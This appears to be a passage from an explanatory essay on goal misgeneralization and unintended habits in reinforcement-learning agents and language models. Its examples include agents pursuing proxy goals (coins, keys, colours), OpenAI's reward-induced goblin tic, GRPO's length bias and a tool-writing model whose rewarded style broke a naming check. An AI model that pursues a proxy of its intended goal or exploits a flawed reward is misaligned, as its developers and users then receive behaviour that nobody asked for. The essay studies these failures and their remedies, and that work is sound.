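A third experiment shows that agents can also learn the wrong goal by overvaluing a useful step towards the right one. The agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Some even tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

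Training episodes that are too short can leave the same kind of ambiguity. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples in a small world with monsters. Shields protected the agents but earned no reward. During 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always around, so the agents learned to gather shields. In 200-step episodes, these agents kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem because the agents experienced a world without monsters.

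### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, as if it had learned to look for the colour instead of the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this interpretation was too simple. One problem was that when the program shrank the screen image for the agent, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The researchers drew new objects in pure colours, shrank the maze to 5 by 5 squares, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

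A colour image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either of those grids, and it earns the same reward either way. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that uses only the green grid can detect both.

In each of their main experiments, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on 1,000 new levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred it, while others still preferred the gem. Given a choice between a red line and a green one on a black background, the agents split about evenly. Their preference in that test explained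 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore partly an arbitrary choice between two grids of numbers, like the choice of which foot to put forward. The remaining variation suggests that some agents had also learned something about shape. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. A designer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such an exception, and could not predict it from the reward.

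### Looking for the situations that matter

Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere works well if the designer already knows that the coin's location is the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proposed a method that does not require this knowledge in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). It uses each level's regret, the shortfall from the best possible return on that level.

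Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the intended goal and some substitute call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no more than ε, this agent meets the stopping criterion. If, after training, pursuing the substitute can lower the return by more than C in a share β of the levels, the agent may lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.02, ε = 0.05, β = 1 and C = 0.8, an agent that loses at most 0.02 on average in training could lose more than 0.8 afterwards.

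Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead minimise the agent's regret in the worst levels. A second program keeps choosing levels where that regret is high. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the program keeps putting the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it. They proved that if an agent can see which level it is in and its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, it loses at most ε on average under any mix of the available levels.

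Regret matters here because some levels may be hard or impossible for any agent. A program that chose levels only for their low returns could fill the training with those levels and never move the cheese. Regret is zero on any level where no agent could do better.

In tests in small mazes, agents trained to minimise regret pursued the wrong goal less often than agents trained on randomly chosen levels. They still pursued it sometimes, because existing methods minimise regret only approximately. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce situations that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those situations, so it would not have helped Whidden's agent, whose reward was the problem.

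Other researchers have tried methods that don't depend on finding such levels during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention describing the task to the agent in words and letting it ask an expert when it meets something unfamiliar. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, an agent first trained with the coin always on the right. It then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward there, and the paper reports that it learned the intended goal.

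### Does the agent want the reward?

These cases have led to a dispute about what reward does to an agent. On one view, an agent maximises its return as well as its senses, memory and training allow. A habit then suggests that the reward is faulty or that the designer has overlooked a constraint.

The view explains and predicts many habits well. Without knowing anything about how the agent learns, we can work out that a memoryless agent in the room with one door should follow the walls. As the view predicts, Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents largely stopped following walls when they had information about the house. The view also explains the endless battles with Zubats and the spinning on the spot, and designers can use it to decide what to change. The mathematics supports it too, because methods such as PPO adjust the network's weights in the direction expected to raise the return.

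Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argued for a different view in the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to act as it did, and the agent need not have any concept of reward, let alone pursue it. In a simple policy-gradient method, the change in the weights w after an action is

Δw = η × A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

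The last factor is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in situation s. The advantage A, which depends on the reward, determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. The step size η is a constant. The reward therefore affects the agent by changing its weights, and the agent doesn't have to observe the reward.

Turner gives the example of an agent that earns a reward when it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that were active just before it, which are about rubbish and bins. If a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, the agent doesn't learn to press the button itself unless it has done so and been rewarded. On this view, it is unsurprising that an agent runs past a coin, because the reward had strengthened its tendency to go right.

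Turner's account also fits Whidden's agent, which avoided Pokémon Centers. A large loss makes the agent less likely to repeat the actions that led up to it, which include both using the computer and walking through the door. Once the agent stops going in, it cannot learn that a visit is harmless, just as the agents in the T-maze stopped getting the experience that would have taught them to use the signal.

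### Evidence and replies

Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the CoinRun levels permeable. The agents' critic, the network that estimates the return, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training. An agent that tried to maximize its critic's estimate would have stopped there. Instead, in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it continued through it to the right.

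However, PPO uses the critic only during training, so the network that chose the actions could not use those estimates. The result supports Turner's account of this kind of learner, but it does not apply to methods such as DQN, which choose the action with the highest estimated return.

Shah and colleagues came closer to a direct test. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. It also received its past rewards as an input. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and kept losing points, even though its input included the losses. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability rather than a wrong goal.

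Defenders of the first view can reply that following the partner had always earned reward in training, so the agent had no reason to learn to check its rewards. It maximised its return in the only situations it was trained for. The same reply applies to the coin and cheese examples.

Habits that lower the return during training itself are harder for the first view to explain. Wang and colleagues' robot went to the second target on its list when another was nearer, and some agents in the water maze kept circling although they could have learned direct routes. Noisy updates or random starting weights could also count as limits, but if anything about the learner counts as a limit, every possible habit is the best the agent could do, and the view no longer predicts anything. It is more useful to name the limit beforehand and then remove it, as Liu and Borisyuk did when they used larger batches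 of experience and the agents learned good routes in the water maze.

Turner's view has the opposite weakness. It explains why an agent might learn to go right instead of going to the coin, but predicting which of the two it will learn also requires a theory of what networks learn most easily. The view applies less well to an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because that agent aims at reward by design. And if training is varied enough, an agent that tracks what currently earns a reward will do better than one with a fixed goal, so the reward may strengthen that ability.

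Both views predict that changing the reward and retraining will change the habit, so most of the Pokémon experiments cannot show which is right. A better test would extend the experiment with the spheres. Researchers could train agents with both reliable and unreliable partners, so that the agents learn to use the record of their rewards, and then freeze the weights. They would then add a floor tile that the agents have never seen and that earns more than any sphere. An agent whose goal is reward should stay on the tile once it has stepped there and seen the result, while an agent whose goal is to visit spheres in the right order should move on. The weights have to stay frozen because further training would soon teach the agent to stay on the tile, whatever its original goal.

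## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning acquire similar habits?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe this process in terms of reinforcement learning. The observation is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the network that gives each possible token a probability. The episode ends when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. The reward is usually a single score for the finished answer. For a mathematics problem, a program can check the result and give 1 or 0. For a joke or a letter, the score often comes from a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

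Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already picked up many habits by learning to imitate a vast amount of existing text. A developer who finds an odd phrase in the finished model therefore has to ask whether reinforcement learning produced it or left it unchanged. Frequency also matters, as it did for wall-following. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) call an expression a tic only if it keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs, and they recommend comparing its frequency with that in human writing of the same kind.

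### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from*, which OpenAI published on April 29, 2026, describes in unusual detail how one such tic developed. The company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though this did not seem alarming at the time.

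The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a clue to the cause. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of them, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions could explain some of this, since a request for playful language encourages odd metaphors. But OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for adopting the Nerdy personality. Its staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Nobody had intended to reward creatures, but whatever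 produced the scores presumably treated them as a sign of playfulness, which makes this a case of reward misspecification.

That explains the goblins in Nerdy responses, but the model also mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, where this reward never applied. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate doubled from 1 in 100 responses to 2 in 100 with the prompt, it would also nearly double without it, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to almost 2 in 10,000.

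Training would produce this pattern if it raised the model's score for "goblin" by the same amount in every context, although OpenAI reports no test of this explanation. A language model gives each possible token a score z and makes the token's probability proportional to eᶻ, so adding c to the score multiplies any small probability by about eᶜ. An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles it. The habit's spread across prompts also fits Alex Turner's view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, because the same weights produce the answers under every prompt.

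### How the goblins outlived their reward

Developers often reuse a model's answers to train it further or to train its successor. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, some of which an earlier model may have written. OpenAI describes how this can create a feedback loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so goblins become more common in the answers the model writes during training. Some of these answers are then used as examples for fine-tuning, and imitating them makes goblins more common still, at which point the habit no longer depends on the original reward.

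A search of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the Codex prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the weights that produce it, and OpenAI published a command to remove the instruction for users who wanted the goblin references back.

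OpenAI found that creature mentions rose, that they were concentrated in Nerdy responses, that the reward favored creature words, and that mentions rose in parallel without the Nerdy prompt. It inferred that the reward caused the habit and that the habit spread from Nerdy training to everything else. This inference is reasonable because the comparison held the task constant and the parallel rise appeared during training. The evidence for the feedback loop is weaker. The fine-tuning data did contain creature words, but OpenAI does not report training one model with those examples and another without them. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 once Nerdy was gone, but this shows only what happens when users stop receiving that prompt. OpenAI also does not report the most decisive figure, the rate of goblin mentions in a model trained from the start without the faulty reward or the examples that were filtered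 out.

### Long wrong answers

A language model can also pick up a habit when its reward is correct, because of how the training algorithm uses that reward. Liu and colleagues found an example in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which many developers use to train models on mathematics and other problems with checkable answers.

For each question, the model writes a group of answers and receives a reward for each. GRPO then computes the advantage of answer i by comparing its reward Rᵢ with the others:

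Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in the answer shares this advantage, but GRPO also divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If it is 100 tokens long, each token receives a penalty of 0.01. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each receives a penalty of 0.001, so training discourages each token only a tenth as strongly. When an answer is correct, each token receives more credit if the answer is short. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones, even though a wrong answer of any length receives a reward of 0.

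Each token is a separate action, and every action in a failed answer led to the same return, so the standard policy-gradient formula applies the full advantage to each token. The division departs from this formula, though it may look fair because both wrong answers receive a total penalty of 1.

Liu and colleagues corrected this in a version they named Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the length of the answer. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, each token of a wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.001 however long the answer is. Dr. GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a group of eight answers, that division triples the advantages if one answer is correct (a standard deviation of 0.33) but only doubles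 them if four are correct (0.5). A similar rescaling step, applied to whole batches, had undone the benefit of advantages when Suau trained agents to fetch a key.

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Dr. GRPO prevented the further growth that occurred under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off. On five sets of test problems, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong answers were much shorter.

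The evidence for a cause is stronger here than for the goblins, because the researchers changed the algorithm, kept the reward and retrained the model. However, they removed both divisions at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing each one. Other work points to the division by length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method with the same division produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect answers than when it learned from correct ones alone. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) links the bias to difficulty, since harder training questions lead to more wrong answers, which increase the pressure towards longer outputs.

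DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that a bias in the training method may account for part of the growth. They also found that the model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. It reflected more often afterwards, but answers with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

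They found the same division in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, although the PPO formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Removing the bias may not be enough to keep answers short. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls Dr. GRPO and a related method, DAPO, only partial remedies for unnecessary length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

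### Can a neutral reward produce a style?

GRPO put pressure on length even though the reward ignored it. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied when a reward that ignores style leaves style unchanged. They define style as the choice between answers with the same meaning, such as "4" and "four".

In their mathematical model, each answer is a single token. There are two possible meanings and M tokens for each, and the reward is 1 for any token with the correct meaning. Each token a has its own weights, wₐ. If the program averages over every answer the model could give, the exact update adds

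η π(a | x) (R(a) − R̄) x

to wₐ, where x is a numerical description of the question, η is the step size, π(a | x) is the token's probability, R(a) is its reward and R̄ is the average reward.

Suppose the model starts with no preference between tokens of the same meaning, so their weights are equal. The tokens then have the same probability and earn the same reward, so they receive the same update and their weights stay equal at every step. With exact updates, a reward that ignores style therefore never creates a preference for one of them over another.

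Real training programs cannot consider every possible answer, so they learn from a sample. Suppose there are six correct tokens and the model samples the third. In the simplest sampled method, that token gains 5/6 of a unit relative to the average for its meaning, and each of the other five loses 1/6. These changes cancel out on average because each token was equally likely to be sampled, but any single rewarded step still creates a preference. Averaging over more samples reduces that preference but may not eliminate it.

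Once the model has a preference, the guarantee no longer holds, and the preference can grow because the update in the formula is proportional to the token's current probability. If two correct tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and wrong tokens make up the remaining 0.2, the average reward is 0.8, which is 0.2 below the reward for a correct token. The first token's update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A preference that began by chance can become a consistent habit this way, as may have happened with the robot that always chose the second target on its list.

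By contrast, Liang and colleagues proved that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a teacher, picks up the teacher's preferred style even with exact updates. Under certain conditions, this alone makes the model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. In one calculation with two tasks, the error on the first task rose from zero to about 13.4% while the model imitated a teacher on the second, then fell to 1.25% with much longer training. With reinforcement learning, the error stayed at zero. This makes the feedback loop in the goblin case more plausible, since a model that imitates examples will copy their quirks along with their content.

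All the tests simulated the small mathematical model, mostly with eight tasks and 12 tokens. Models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less than those trained by imitation at every matching step size, and the reinforcement learning results with sampled answers approached the exact ones as the number of samples grew. The theorem does not cover real language models, which use sampled updates, write answers of many tokens and start with some outputs already much more likely than others because of pretraining.

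### A coding style that broke a rule

A style can also help a model at first and then spread to answers where it does harm. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write small tools for solving puzzles and mathematics problems. Each tool consists of a Python function and a schema that describes the function's name and inputs. Another model reads only the schema to use the tool, so the tool is useless if the schema names a function that isn't in the code.

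In an early training run, the reward had three parts: a check that names and inputs matched, the share of test questions that a second model answered correctly with the tool, and a grade from a judge model. Nearly everything improved for the first five steps, but then the model began to get the names wrong again.

| Training step | Tools with a name mismatch | Test questions answered correctly |
|---:|---:|---:|
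| 1 | 23.4% | 38.6% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 68.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| 6 | 13.5% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 14.1% | 33.2% |

Tam and colleagues read the logs to find out why. In steps 3 to 5, tools that split their work among several helper functions had tended to score well. The researchers believe the model learned this style and then took it so far that none of the functions had the name given in the schema. In one example, the schema named a function, find_lcm, that the code did not define as directly callable.

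They also blame the judge, which halved its grade for a missing name instead of giving zero. Because the judge's grade counted for half, a broken tool with a grade of 0.4 could still earn 0.2. But they also write that the program stopped scoring such tools before the judge graded them, in which case the tools earned nothing. The judge could then have encouraged the habit only indirectly, by giving high grades to tools that had many helper functions and still passed the check.

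After step 5, the program also replaced the evaluator, the model that tried out the tools, with a copy of the model in training. This is unlikely to explain the first jump in mismatches, because the name check comes before the test questions and the update after step 5 used scores from the old evaluator. It could have contributed to the results at step 7. With tools that passed the check, the new evaluator answered an average of 5.26 of 8 questions, only slightly fewer than the old evaluator's 5.44.

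The explanation is plausible but rests on the logs of one run. Researchers could test it directly by training one model with a reward for helper functions and one without, then counting the mismatches in each. If Tam and colleagues are right, the case resembles policy confounding, with helper functions as the misleading cue.

### Tics whose cause is still uncertain

Several other habits that researchers and journalists described in 2026 have less certain causes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models inserted stray non-English tokens into stories when they trained directly on their own assessments of their writing, though it gives only an example and no count. Training with a baseline method called RaR also raised a measure of repeated phrases from 11.51 to 13.58. The paper's own method, which compares stories in pairs and introduces tasks in stages, lowered it to 7.52. The paper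 attributes both habits to judges that fail to penalise them.

A more familiar tic is rejecting a plain description in favour of a grand one. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The article covers *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a study named after the Greek term for this figure of speech. The study found early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others.

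*Artificial Epanorthosis* names two likely sources of the habit, the advertising and motivational writing in pretraining data and the later training on human preferences, and considers the second probably decisive. The support for this is indirect and comes mainly from Juzek and Ward's work on overused words such as "delve". They found no evidence that the raw training data or the network's design was responsible. Their comparisons were consistent with an effect of preference training but did not establish one, and Wu and colleagues also regard the mechanism as unsettled.

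Habits can affect what a model does as well as what it writes. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which sometimes called the same tool with identical inputs more than once in a single response. Three days later, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that did this less. Wu and colleagues, who describe the episode, do not connect the repeated calls to any part of the training, though they note that their frequency depended on the software running the model.

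Newer models also swear more. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), a report from the testing company Vals found that they swear mostly when stuck and mostly to themselves. The models could have picked this up from human text, since people also swear at problems they can't solve. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training strengthened the habit.

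### How far the likeness to wall-following goes

Like wall-following, the goblins and the long wrong answers were consistent and unplanned, and no term in the reward referred to them. OpenAI writes that the goblins did not appear as a drop in a test score or a spike in a training graph. People noticed them by reading the answers, much as Wijmans and colleagues noticed wall-following by plotting their agents' paths.

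The causes are different, however. The blind agents lacked information about the house, whereas a language model answering a question has access to the whole question and everything it has written so far. More information or a better memory would not have removed the goblins or corrected the way GRPO divides its penalties. The developers had to change the reward, the training data or the algorithm.

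Wall-following also helped the blind agents, whereas mentioning a goblin doesn't improve an explanation and extra length doesn't correct a wrong answer. The helper functions in the tool-making study are more like wall-following, because they accompanied better tools until they began to interfere with the names.

A single mention of a goblin may be charming, and it becomes tiresome only when goblins turn up in one conversation after another. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no information about how often it has mentioned them in others. Giving it a record of its past answers would not be enough to stop the repetition, because a reward that scores one answer at a time does not favor using the record. The reward would also have to depend on what the model had written in other conversations.
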